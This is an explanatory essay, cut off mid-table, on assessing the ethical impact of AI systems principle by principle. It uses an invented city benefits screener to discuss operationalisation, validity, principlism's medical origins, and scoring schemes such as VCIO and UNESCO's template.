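# Assessing the ethical impact of AI systems by principle, and which principles resist measurement

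## What an ethical impact assessment is and what it means to measure a principle

An ethical impact assessment is a structured study of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system affects people, in which assessors judge those effects against stated values. They can carry it out before or during the system's use. The values are usually listed as principles, which are general moral requirements such as fairness, accountability or respect for human rights. A principle does not specify what to do in a given case, so much of the work is turning principles into something an assessor can check. This is far easier for some principles than for others.

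Environmental, social and privacy impact assessments came before those for AI systems. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) takes its general definition from the International Association for Impact Assessment, which describes impact assessment as a structured way of thinking through what a proposed action would do to people and their environment while there is still time to change or drop the proposal. The reviewers collected 181 documents up to September 2021 and found 38 that gave practical guidance for assessing AI. These shared some themes but did not agree on content, structure or implementation. The reviewers concluded that such assessments serve best as prompts for reflection and discussion, a more modest use than producing a score.

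Official templates have followed. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI systems. It opens with scoping questions, including whether AI is a proportionate means to the stated aim, then goes through UNESCO's principles one at a time, with questions about safeguards and about good and bad effects. In 2025 ISO, the international standards body, published ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on the same kind of assessment. Neither settles what makes an assessment good. Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno's *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, which predates the ISO standard, found no consensus on this and offers its own checklist. One item is whether the organisation can still stop the project if the harm proves too great. An assessment of a project that can no longer be stopped hardly fits the association's definition.

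### The benefits screener

In this invented example, a city handles 10,000 applications for welfare benefits a year, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. Because of error or fraud, 800 claims in group A and 400 in group B are wrong. The city uses a model to flag applications for investigation. It flags 800 in group A, 400 of them correctly, and 400 in group B, 200 of them correctly. Flagged applicants wait weeks for payment while investigators check their claims. AI regulation calls the city the deployer, because it uses the system, and the organisation that develops the system the provider.

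| Applications per year | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong claims | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Flagged | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Flagged, claim wrong | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Flagged, claim correct | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Not flagged, claim wrong | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Not flagged, claim correct | 6,800 | 1,400 | 8,200 |

A real city would not have all of these numbers. Its investigators would look only at the flagged claims, so the city would not know about the 600 wrong claims the model misses unless it also investigated a random sample of the unflagged claims.

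### Audits, legal checks and tests of moral reasoning

Three other exercises resemble an ethical impact assessment but are used to answer different questions. The most similar is the audit, which Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, describes as a structured process in which an examiner checks an organisation's past or present conduct against predefined standards, regulations or norms. He stresses that the examiner should be independent. An impact assessment is more open-ended, and the team responsible for the project often does it, as UNESCO expects. In the case of the benefits screener, an auditor might check whether caseworkers reviewed every flag, as city policy required, while an impact assessor would ask how waiting several weeks without money affects people.

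In practice, impact assessments and audits overlap. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) counts evaluations after launch as impact assessments too, so timing does not separate them from audits. Subject matter does not separate them either, since *Impact Matters!* (2026) sets out an audit method for outsiders, applied after the fact, that covers a system's effects on sustainability and the public interest. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) draws a more useful distinction between compliance audits, which compare a system's behaviour with precise benchmarks, and ethics-based audits, which lack such benchmarks and have to use open-ended questions. An ethics-based audit is close to an impact assessment by an outsider and has the same measurement problems.

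A legal compliance check establishes whether a system meets legal requirements. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes ethics as concerning what ought to be done "over and above the existing regulation". If the law allows the city to withhold payment during an investigation, the wait is legal but may still be unethical. Legal and ethical assessments overlap where the law itself calls for an assessment of effects on people, as the EU's AI Act does for fundamental rights.

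Testing a chatbot's moral reasoning is also called AI ethics, but it is further removed from impact assessment. For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,000 moral dilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about them, each weighted from −3 to +3. A second language model checks which criteria a chatbot's reasoning meets, and the weighted result is the score. Frontier models did not do especially well. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute much of this to the test's set-up. They had three frontier models write criteria for a sample of 100 cases, as the experts had done, and the models captured 83.6 to 89.0 percent of what the experts had written. The same models' open-ended answers had scored between 68.2 and 71.9 percent.

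The conflicting chatbot studies examine the quality of a model's moral reasoning. The benefits screener does no moral reasoning, but it still determines who waits for money. A chatbot with a perfect score could also do harm if a city put it to a bad use.

### From a principle to a threshold

To measure a principle, an assessor has to turn a general requirement into things that people can observe, with a rule for interpreting them. This is called operationalisation. An indicator is an observable fact that the assessor takes as a sign of how far a system meets the principle. A metric is an indicator expressed as a number and obtained by a fixed procedure. A threshold is the value of the metric at which the system counts as unacceptable or needs action.

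For the benefits screener, the city might decide that the principle of doing no harm means, among other things, that nobody with a correct claim should go without money because of the model. The indicator is whether a correct claim had to wait after a flag. The metric is the number of such claims in a year, which is 600. The threshold is the number at which the city would change the model or switch it off, and the count of 600 does not help the city choose it. The city could instead have measured the total number of days these people waited. That total would fall if the city hired more investigators, but the count would stay at 600.

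Researchers therefore make many decisions before they count anything. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, use a four-level scheme from political science to keep these decisions in view. The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word. Researchers narrow it to an explicit definition with indicators, then build instruments, such as a questionnaire or instructions for human raters, to produce measurements. The paper's example is text that demeans social groups. The definition names the groups and lists observable patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal. Raters count these patterns in a system's output, and the total is the measurement.

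One reason to make definition a separate step is that people who could not judge a piece of software can still argue about a definition. Applicants to the city might reply that the wait matters less to them than being under suspicion. The count of 600 would then measure the wrong thing, however carefully the city counts. If the definition exists only inside the instrument, applicants have little chance to notice the problem.

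Many steps can separate a principle from the data used to measure it. *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous systems, breaks five principles of responsible AI down into testable attributes, then into behaviours, then into data recorded during tests. In one example, the attribute is object detection, the behaviour is detecting objects relevant to the task, and the data records that the system detected a specific vehicle. That detection is easy to establish, but how much it shows about responsibility depends on every step linking it to the principle.

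Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. The number of books on someone's shelves, for example, is a poor measure of how much that person reads. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a case from US health care in which models chose patients for extra help according to their expected costs, on the assumption that high costs meant great need. But people with poor access to care cost less than others who are equally ill, and in one such model only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. Costs were easy to record but were the wrong measure of need. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and must be supported with evidence.

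Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different assessors, give the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach again use a benefits system as their example, the UK's Universal Credit, which measured monthly income over a window that began when a person applied. Two monthly wages of £1,000 could fall into one window and count as an income of £2,000. The same earnings therefore gave different results depending on the date of the claim, and people lost money they needed.

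For impact assessments, agreement between assessors matters at least as much, since people fill in most of the answers. But a measure can produce high agreement and still be open to doubt. When Chiu and colleagues had two experts independently grade the same chatbot answers, agreement was high (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This doesn't answer Zhu and Lazar's objection, which is about what the grades measure. Zhu and Lazar's own measure is open to a similar question. A very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, captured 81.2 percent of the experts' criteria, not far behind the frontier models. Small models may have more moral knowledge than anyone thought, or listing considerations may be too easy a test.

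An ordinal scale ranks levels but does not specify how far apart they are. Assessments often use an ordinal scale of low, medium and high. An assessor who writes these as 1, 2 and 3 and takes an average is treating the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high, which usually nobody has shown.

### Four senses of "resists measurement"

People who call a principle unmeasurable can mean any of the four things described below, or several at once. Each calls for a different remedy: an argument about values, better observation, a decision, or following people up over time.

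1. No agreed definition. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested": it has several meanings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. Two residents might disagree over whether the benefits screener should flag both groups at the same rate or make mistakes about both at the same rate. Each rate is easy to calculate. In Jacobs and Wallach's view, disputes over the mathematics of fairness are very often disputes of this kind, about values, in a form that shuts out most of the people affected.

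2. No observable sign. Many concepts are invisible in themselves and still leave usable traces, as social and economic position does in income, wealth and education. The difficulty is serious when no trace seems good enough. An applicant who feels humiliated by an investigation leaves no mark in the city's records. Researchers do have questionnaires on whether people feel that a system treats them as less than human, so dignity is not wholly out of reach. But a questionnaire would miss anyone who gave up the claim and went away.

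3. No agreed threshold. Here the number exists and nobody can say when it is bad enough to act on. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, gathered 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers. Only 213 of them, about 27 percent, came with an explicit criterion for reading the result, and few of the papers behind those 213 discussed where a threshold should lie. Some of this is reasonable, since what is tolerable depends on the setting. ISO/IEC 42005 has a clause on establishing thresholds as part of an organisation's own assessment process. For the benefits screener, then, somebody at the city would have to decide whether 600 is too many, and defend the answer.

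4. No way to trace the number to a harm. Rismani and colleagues borrow a distinction from safety engineering. A hazard is a condition in which some property of a system is outside its safe bounds. A harm is the bad experience that a person then has. Most of the measures they found point to hazards, and in no case had researchers followed a measurement of one component, such as the model or its data, through to a harm that users experienced. Their search covered computing papers published up to August 2023, so later work or other disciplines may have done better. The gap is easy to see in the invented city. Of the 600 people with correct claims who wait, one may lose a flat over unpaid rent and another may live on savings and barely notice, and the count is 600 either way.

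## Why organise an assessment around principles, and how to choose them

Before an assessor can operationalise a principle, someone has to decide to organise the assessment by principle and choose which principles to use. Jordan, Fazelpour and colleagues propose a typical design of this kind in *Creating a Tool to Reproducibly Estimate the Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Assessors answer questions about a system's probable uses under headings such as human rights and bias, then scale and weight the answers to produce a score. The same questions could be grouped under other headings, such as kinds of harm or legal rights, so the choice of principles needs justification.

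Defenders of organising an assessment around principles argue that people who disagree about moral theory can still agree on principles, and that organisations in different countries and sectors keep listing the same ones. They also argue that these principles together cover the kinds of harm people already recognise, and that assessors can divide each principle into practices they can observe. If all this is true, a city can expect its residents to endorse the list and its staff to be able to check AI systems against it.

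### From medical research to AI ethics

The approach comes from medicine. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, US researchers observed the untreated disease in disadvantaged black men and withheld an effective treatment long after it became generally available. A 1974 law passed in response to this and other abuses created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to identify the principles that research on people should follow. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) argues that rules often fail to cover complex situations, sometimes conflict and can be hard to interpret, and that broader principles give people a basis for writing and criticising those rules.

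The Commission chose three principles and attached a practice to each. Respect for persons calls for informed consent, beneficence (the duty to do good and avoid harm) for an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice for care in selecting research subjects. It then divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, which a reviewer can check separately. It did not expect principles to settle every case. For example, respect for persons seems to require both that prisoners be free to volunteer for research and that they be protected, since prison can put subtle pressure on their choice.

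Tom Beauchamp, listed in the National Commission's *Belmont Report* as a staff philosopher, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress in the same year. Their four principles are respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence and justice. Philosophers call the approach principlism. *Principled effects* reports that Beauchamp and Childress describe it as "mid-level", below the grand theories of ethics. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) defines the two operations needed to apply it: specification, which adds content to a general principle, and balancing, which determines the relative weight of principles that conflict. In *Beauchamp and Childress's principlism turns forty*, Symons quotes the two as holding that the principles apply in all societies and that these operations leave room for justified local differences. The four principles are still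 used as a standard. The benchmark *PrinciplismQA* (2025) tests language models on medical ethics against them.

### How far the agreement goes

A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, and a believer in strict duties can both accept "do no harm", for different reasons. *Principlism's Balancing Act* objects that people still have to rely on their ethical theories when they use the principles, because specifying and balancing principles both depend on a view of what is good and bad for people. The objection seems right about balancing, since a city needs such a view to weigh an applicant's weeks without money against the cost of paying wrong claims. But its officials can list the screener's effects and collect evidence on them before they weigh anything, and agreement on principles may be enough for that part of the work.

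Surveys of published guidelines provide evidence that the same principles recur. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents and found eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six appeared in fewer than half: beneficence in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

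Fjeld and colleagues (2020) mapped 36 documents and found eight themes, which Havrda and Rakova (2020) use as a common core in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*. The themes are privacy, accountability, transparency, fairness, safety and security, human control of technology, the responsibility of professionals and the promotion of human values. Their overlap with the five most common principles in Jobin and colleagues' larger survey is good evidence of what organisations that write guidelines favour, but weaker evidence of what people in general favour. Of the 84 documents in that survey, 34 came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies. Jobin and colleagues searched in only five European languages, so they may have missed some documents.

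How much agreement a survey finds also depends on how the researchers sort the documents. Jobin and colleagues included non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress and the ability to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness". A guideline that asks only for unbiased data and one that asks only for an appeals process therefore count as agreeing. Researchers can even disagree about which principles a single document contains. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists fairness among the four principles of the European Commission's expert group, with respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and explicability. *All that glitters is not gold* (Rees and Müller, 2022) treats the same document's three broader headings (lawful, ethical and robust) as its principles, and marks fairness as absent.

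Mittelstadt suspects that much of the agreement is only verbal. Fairness and dignity are vague terms, so people can endorse them while holding incompatible ideas of what they require. The benefits screener flags 10 percent of applications in group A and 20 percent in group B. Residents who disagree about whether that is fair could all sign a statement in favour of fairness. The city would still learn from the statement that it has to compare the groups, but not how to interpret the comparison.

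Principles cover the recognised harms almost by construction, since people wrote the lists with those harms in mind. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argue that most work on responsible AI concentrates on a few issues, above all bias and transparency in particular models. It gives less attention to psychological health, relationships between people, social cohesion, and harms that many systems cause together over time. For example, a landlord's software might reject an applicant because of rent arrears that began when the city's screener stopped a payment. An assessor who applies the usual principles to each system separately could easily miss this.

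Assessors can divide only some principles into observable practices. Of Australia's eight official principles, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, treat transparency, contestability (people's ability to challenge a system's use or output) and accountability as matters of governance. For these, an assessor can look for something definite, such as a timely process for challenging a decision. They treat the other five, which include fairness, reliability and human wellbeing, as qualities to build into the system. Engineers can measure reliability. For wellbeing, the suggested sign is whether developers captured stakeholders' requirements accurately and consulted people about trade-offs, but a city could do both and still make applicants' lives worse.

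Mittelstadt adds that people can agree on a principle and still disagree on the requirements derived from it. Each step in the derivation needs its own justification. For example, residents may agree that applicants should be able to contest a flag without agreeing that an online form with a reply in 30 days is good enough.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt's main argument is that principles work in medicine because of the institutions around them, and that AI development lacks four of these supports.

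- **Common aims.** Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the patient's interest. Private developers have no such duty to the people their systems affect, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders.
- **Professional norms.** The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847 and has revised it since, and the profession has learned from its failures. The codes of the main computing associations are short and contain little specific advice.
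- **Tested methods.** Medicine has ethics committees, licensing schemes and precedents that connect principles to daily decisions. Researchers have tried methods for building values into technology mostly in universities.
- **Enforcement.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A computing association can expel a member, who can usually go on working.

Some of the evidence he cites concerns codes of conduct in general. One study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on the decisions of software professionals and students. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

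These findings count against publishing a list of principles and hoping that developers follow it. The objection applies less to an impact assessment, because somebody has to ask the questions and write down the answers, and Mittelstadt himself recommends ethical review and independent audits. He also allows that public bodies may have an implicit commitment to the public interest that companies lack. Even so, the city wants to save money and the applicants want to be paid on time. If nobody has the authority to change the screener in response to the assessment's findings, the objection applies to the assessment too.

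One reply is to specify principles for a single domain, where people share more aims and face similar cases. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) offers a method for doing this in defence. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns seven principles into requirements for chatbots that act as companions or confidants. Specifying principles makes the requirements clearer, but someone still has to choose how to interpret each principle.

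*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) responds that critics expect principles to function as rules. It argues that a community has to turn its principles into standards and rules, and that the principles are not at fault if the community fails to do so. Defenders of principlism also argue that principles shape a profession's culture before anyone writes a rule. Respect for patient autonomy, for example, helped displace the attitude that the doctor knows best. These defenders accept that principles also need the support of regulation, so they disagree with Mittelstadt less than it first appears. His evidence on codes also fits their view, since the codes that worked were part of an organisation's culture.

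Recent work gives little sign that the AI field has closed the gap. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) named abstract language and insufficient practical guidance among the barriers to adoption, and developed a tool with industry practitioners in response. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes organisations that struggle to apply their principles in everyday development, evaluation and release. Better guidance may not be enough, because *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites surveys in which developers understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but reported pressure to put performance and innovation first.

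None of these replies provides a rule for resolving conflicts between principles. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) gives this as one reason to go beyond principlism, since practitioners cannot tell which conflicting principle takes precedence. The city faces such a conflict early on, because it can compare how the screener treats groups A and B only if it records each applicant's group, which some applicants will regard as private.

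### Other ways to organise an assessment

An assessor can also organise the work by harm, legal right, effect on well-being or moral theory. The approaches overlap, and a good assessor could reach most findings through any of them, but each makes some findings easier to miss.

| Organised by | A question about the benefits screener | What it brings out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Can an applicant challenge a flag? | Wrongs that may leave no lasting damage, such as a decision without reasons | How much worse the same wrong is for some people than for others |
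| Harm | Who falls behind on rent during the wait? | Severity, and how the damage comes about | Benefits, and wrongs that do no visible damage |
| Legal right | Does stopping the payment interfere with a right? | Claims that a court might enforce | Harms that the law allows |
| Well-being | How do applicants' lives change after a flag? | Unexpected effects, good or bad | Unfair treatment of people whose lives go on much as before |
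| Moral theory | Does finding 600 wrong claims justify delaying 600 correct ones? | A reason for ranking one consideration above another | Considerations that the chosen theory leaves out |

Harm-based lists start from the person affected. *The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Deck*, a set of cards for design teams, lists areas of impact such as finances, emotions, reputation and liberty. Xu and colleagues also sort the dangers of companion chatbots by how the harm comes about. A chatbot can amplify distress, confirm a delusion or gradually displace a user's other relationships, even if no single message looks wrong. They also warn against relying on a list of vulnerable groups, because no such list is complete and people's circumstances change. In the invented city, a comparison of group A with group B would not reveal that someone in either group who has just lost a job and has no savings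 may suffer far more from the wait than the average applicant.

The best-developed well-being approach is IEEE 7010, a recommended practice that the engineering association IEEE issued in 2020. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write it, describe its five activities in *IEEE 7010*. The organisation first analyses the system internally and asks users and other affected people what effects they experience or expect. It then chooses indicators, preferably ones that earlier research has validated, from twelve domains of well-being, including health, work, community and the economy. It collects data before the system has had its effects and again over time, uses the results to improve the system, and repeats the process.

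The same paper criticises methods that emphasise good design processes "while failing to actually assess impacts". A principle-based assessment is open to the same criticism. The city could publish an explanation of the screener, name an official to answer for it and set up an appeals process, and still not know whether anyone had lost a flat.

Many established well-being indicators describe whole countries, while the screener affects 1,200 flagged applicants a year. Those applicants' rent arrears might also have risen without the screener. Havrda and Rakova suggest borrowing from public policy evaluation, where one standard method compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The city could compare flagged applicants whose claims were correct with similar applicants who were not flagged. The comparison would be imperfect, because whatever led the model to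 flag some applicants might also affect their finances.

A moral theory would resolve conflicts between principles for anyone who accepts the theory. *(No) Separation of Concerns* objects that principlism neglects traditions such as utilitarian and duty ethics. A utilitarian assessor could in principle add up the screener's gains and losses, given some way to compare them. An assessor who starts from duties might ask whether the city may treat a person as a suspect on statistical grounds at all. Both approaches are worth considering, but if the city relied on one theory alone, it would lose the support of residents who reject that theory, and the original reason for using principles was to win such support.

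An assessment can also combine these approaches. Havrda and Rakova suggest measures for the eight themes from Fjeld and colleagues, using an invented AI assistant for parents as their example. Under privacy, one measure is whether users know which personal data the system collects. They offer their method as a supplement to other approaches. For a public body, it seems most sensible to use principles as headings, data about people's lives as much of the evidence, and a list of harms to check what the headings leave out.

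### Choosing a list for the benefits screener

The city could adopt existing principles instead of writing its own, such as UNESCO's, which come with a template for public buyers, or Australia's eight. The wording matters more than the issuer's prestige. Australia's list makes contestability a separate principle, while the survey by Jobin and colleagues places redress and challenge under justice and fairness. A separate principle is better for the screener, because the city stops payment before an applicant can reply.

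Rees and Müller report that guidelines typically contain between three and ten principles. A short list is easier to explain, but its headings are so broad that an assessor can answer one part of a question and overlook the rest. A long list takes more work and produces more overlap. The city can test a draft list by writing down the harms it already knows about and placing each under a principle. Weeks without money belong under wellbeing, the double flag rate in group B under fairness, and a flag without reasons under transparency. If a harm has no obvious place, the list is too short or its headings are too vague. If exactly the same evidence falls under two headings, the city probably needs only one.

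Somebody with authority has to approve the list, but it should not be the screener's provider, which has an interest in the questions it can answer well. The city has an interest too. IEEE 7010 calls for organisations to consult the people a system affects as well as its users, which here would mean applicants, including some whom the model has wrongly flagged. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* studies how preferences among principles vary across cultures and contexts. Such research can inform the choice, but the city still has to ask its own applicants. It should not settle the list by a vote alone, because a majority might rank privacy low while the few people whom a leak would endanger rank it first.

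Principles often overlap. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), a study of the instructions that people write for AI coding agents, used Australia's list and found unclear boundaries, especially among human-centred values, fairness and accountability. The researchers assigned each instruction to the most specific principle that it put into practice. The city can adapt this rule. For example, the higher flag rate in group B is relevant to both fairness and human rights, since it may amount to discrimination. The assessor can record the rate once, under fairness, and refer to it under human rights, where the legal question is different. If the city later adds up scores, it should count the rate only once.

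When two principles conflict, moving the evidence to another heading does not resolve the conflict. To compare the two groups, the city has to decide whether to record group membership, who may see it and how long to keep it. It should write down its reasons before it sees the results, because afterwards officials may be tempted to use privacy as an excuse to reject the comparison.

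## Turning a principle into questions and scores

Once the city has its list of principles, it needs a way to turn each one into a score. A principle does not determine which questions to ask or how to scale and weight the answers, so two careful teams can start from the same principle and measure different things.

### The 2019 draft tool

Jordan and colleagues drafted their tool at a summer institute on AI and society in Edmonton, Canada, in July 2019. The organisers, Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, describe the event in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (2019). The 80 participants chose eight projects from twelve proposals and worked on them for a day and a half. The organisers published the results within weeks and called them provisional, so the tool is best read as the outline of a method.

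The group divided a principle into areas of concern, turned those into questions about observable practices and procedures, and assigned a number to each possible answer. They added up the numbers to score how well a project conformed to the principle, though they had not fully settled the weights.

Jordan and colleagues started with human rights, which they called "a decidedly difficult concept to measure". They proposed similar scores for other principles, including safety, explainability and people's freedom to make their own decisions, and demonstrated the method on human rights and bias. That they could score something they found so hard to measure is a reason for caution, because numbered answers to any set of questions can be added up, even if the answers have little to do with the principle.

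According to Parson and colleagues, the group stressed that people could misread or misuse such scores. One danger is false precision, where a project with 71 points looks better than one with 68 even if the questions are far too rough to separate them. Another is that people stop discussing a project once it has a score.

### Choosing the questions

*From Principles to Practice*, published by the AI Ethics Impact Group in 2020, gives the most detailed account of how to turn a principle into questions. The group was led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, and included computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. Its model has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). Values are what this report calls principles. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value, indicators are questions used to check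 whether the system meets the criteria, and observables are the graded answers.

For transparency, the group suggests three criteria: disclosure of where the data came from, disclosure of the model's properties, and accessibility. Under these it lists twelve indicators. One is who has access to information about the data and the model. An assessor can find out which of its observables applies, ranging from everyone, to all people directly affected, to intermediaries such as regulators and courts, to nobody.

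The group insists that nobody can deduce a lower level from a higher one. In its example, people who drink from a lake and people who fish in it can all want good water quality, but drinking water should contain less phosphate than is best for the fish. Phosphate is easy to measure, but the same reading can be good by one criterion and bad by the other. Choosing the criterion therefore means deciding whose interests count, and the group wants people to debate this at every level instead of leaving the lower levels to technicians.

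UNESCO's template covers transparency and accountability in one section. The questions cover whether people know an AI system was involved in a decision about them, who audits the system, how far outsiders can inspect it, and what happens to complaints. Some need only a yes or no, but others, such as who reviews complaints and how long the review takes, require a name or a deadline and are harder to answer with a vague assurance.

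A city that buys its model from a provider may be unable to answer many of these questions. UNESCO suggests sending some of them to the companies bidding for the contract and using the replies to help choose a supplier. This would give bidders a reason to describe their systems favorably, so the city would need to check the answers that matter most.

Another way to limit arguments about the questions is to base them on existing law. *Crossing the principle–practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) does this for Brazil, which had no specific AI law at the time. A short preliminary survey determines which of four questionnaires a project needs. They cover data protection, children and adolescents, discrimination, and consumer rights, and each question bears on at least three ethical principles. The law gives assessors a firmer reference point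 than a word like "fair", but it also limits what they will find. This is partly why the method adds a more open survey about the system's purpose, its intended users and how developers considered those users' needs.

Corrêa and colleagues criticise the VCIO model for not making clear where its six values come from. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *From principles to practice* (2020), a post announcing the model, mentions an analysis of more than 100 guidelines, but the critics object that nobody can see how the group carried it out. Corrêa and colleagues drew their own principles from a review of 200 guidelines that they published with its data, which makes their choice easier to check.

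### From answers to a score

Corrêa and colleagues' method, ethical problem-solving, uses the simplest arithmetic. An answer can raise the system's impact score for a principle by up to 1 point, leave it unchanged, or lower it by up to 1 point if the developers have taken measures to reduce the harm. The impact on the principle is the points scored divided by the maximum possible. For example, a project that scored 4 out of a possible 8 points on privacy would have a privacy impact of 0.5. A higher number means a worse impact, whereas in the 2019 tool it meant closer conformity with the principle.

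The researchers mainly wanted to detect failures, so they made it easier to gain points than to lose them, with only about a fifth of the available score reducing the impact. They say they are unsure about the numbers. Turning legal standards into quantities assumes that a point represents the same amount of ethical concern wherever it appears, which they regard as an unsolved problem in moral philosophy.

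For this reason a board of human evaluators, independent of the developers, decides the result instead of the numbers. The board reads the scores and the open survey, then rates the system's impact as low, intermediate or high on each of six principles. The ratings determine which recommendations the developers receive, along with instructions and worked examples of the tools they need. Using a board protects the process from a badly designed formula but makes the result depend on the board's judgment. Corrêa and colleagues list the subjective views of its members among the method's weaknesses.

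UNESCO relies on judgement from the start. For each harm it foresees, a project team rates how grave and how likely the harm is and how far it could be put right, and describes how many people it would affect and for how long. Gravity has four levels, including "serious", which covers a temporary degradation of someone's dignity, autonomy or physical or psychological integrity, and "critical", which covers significant and enduring harm. In the invented city, several weeks without money might be serious and losing a flat might be critical, but an assessor could argue for a higher or lower level in either case. UNESCO acknowledges that severity depends in part on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams" and encourages them to justify each rating at length.

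The AI Ethics Impact Group proposes a label like the energy label on a fridge, with a separate grade for each of its six values. The grades describe the system, whatever its use. A second tool, the risk matrix, classifies each use by how much harm it could do and how far people depend on the decision. Applicants assessed by the benefits screener depend heavily on its decision because they cannot take their claim to another city. The matrix has five classes, from uses that need no ethical requirements to uses for which nobody should employ such a system. Regulators could demand higher grades for uses in the higher classes.

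Corrêa and colleagues object that this leaves the minimum requirements to companies, users or governments, so a company could set itself an easy standard. But the separation helps when the city and the provider disagree about whether the screener is acceptable, because they can at least establish whether their dispute is about what the system is like or about how much transparency a benefits decision requires.

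Software can now do the arithmetic. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) offers a questionnaire on the severity and likelihood of risks in six categories, with the results shown on a radar chart. The chart makes it easy to see where a system does badly, but it can also make rough judgements look like measurements.

### Justifying a metric

An assessor who has chosen a question still has to explain why the answer is a good measure of the principle. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that reporting every available metric does not avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide which results matter when they conflict. They compare a poor choice of metrics to greenwashing, in which a company publishes only the environmental figures on which it does well.

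The proposed justification has two steps. The first goes from a concept, such as fairness, to a conception, which is a more specific interpretation of it. The assessor asks what purpose the concept ought to serve for people in this setting, then picks the conception that serves it best. That purpose may differ from how people currently use the concept, since a society can use talk of justice to defend unjust punishments.

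The second step turns the conception into a metric. The assessor breaks the conception down into things that can be measured, justifies including each one, and gives reasons or evidence for the weights. Weights are easy to make up, so an assessor who counts one question twice as heavily as another should be able to say why.

In insurance, the right fairness metric depends on the conception of fairness behind it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss work by Baumann and Loi, who see insurance as a way for people to share costs and therefore connect fairness with solidarity. On one conception, everyone in the group shares all the risks, as in some health insurance. A fairness metric should then show how much premiums differ and whether everyone can afford them. On another conception, only people who face similar risks share the costs of bad luck. It is then fair to charge young drivers more if they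 have more crashes, so a metric should not count every difference in premiums as unfair.

The method shows the reasons for a metric, but people can still disagree with them. Buijsman's earlier work on bank loans took its conception of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the people who are worst off. From this Buijsman derived a metric based on how often different groups receive loans they cannot repay, because simulations suggested that these loans harmed borrowers most. Buijsman derived the metric carefully but, as the 2025 chapter admits, had offered no defence for choosing Rawls's conception beyond its influence on the debate. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also warn that a single metric rarely captures a whole concept, so the method often produces a set of metrics.

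### A transparency score for the benefits screener

In the invented city, transparency could mean several things, such as letting researchers inspect the model or telling applicants why their money has stopped. If its main purpose is to let the 600 flagged applicants with correct claims clear up the mistake quickly, it should mean that a flagged applicant can find out what happened and why. Giving applicants reasons then deserves more weight than giving access to technical documents.

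Suppose the city chooses four questions and scores the answer to each from 0 to 3. The first question draws on UNESCO's template, and the last two draw on the VCIO model.

| Question | Weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the city tell applicants that a model flagged them? | 20% | No | Only on its website | Only if they ask | In a letter to each of them |
| Does it tell them why? | 40% | No | How the model works in general | The main reason for this flag | All the reasons, with the data used |
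| Has it made sure that applicants can understand the letter? | 20% | No | Staff checked the wording | Applicants can ask for help | It tested the letter with applicants |
| Who can see information about the data and the model? | 20% | Nobody | Oversight bodies | Flagged applicants | Everyone |

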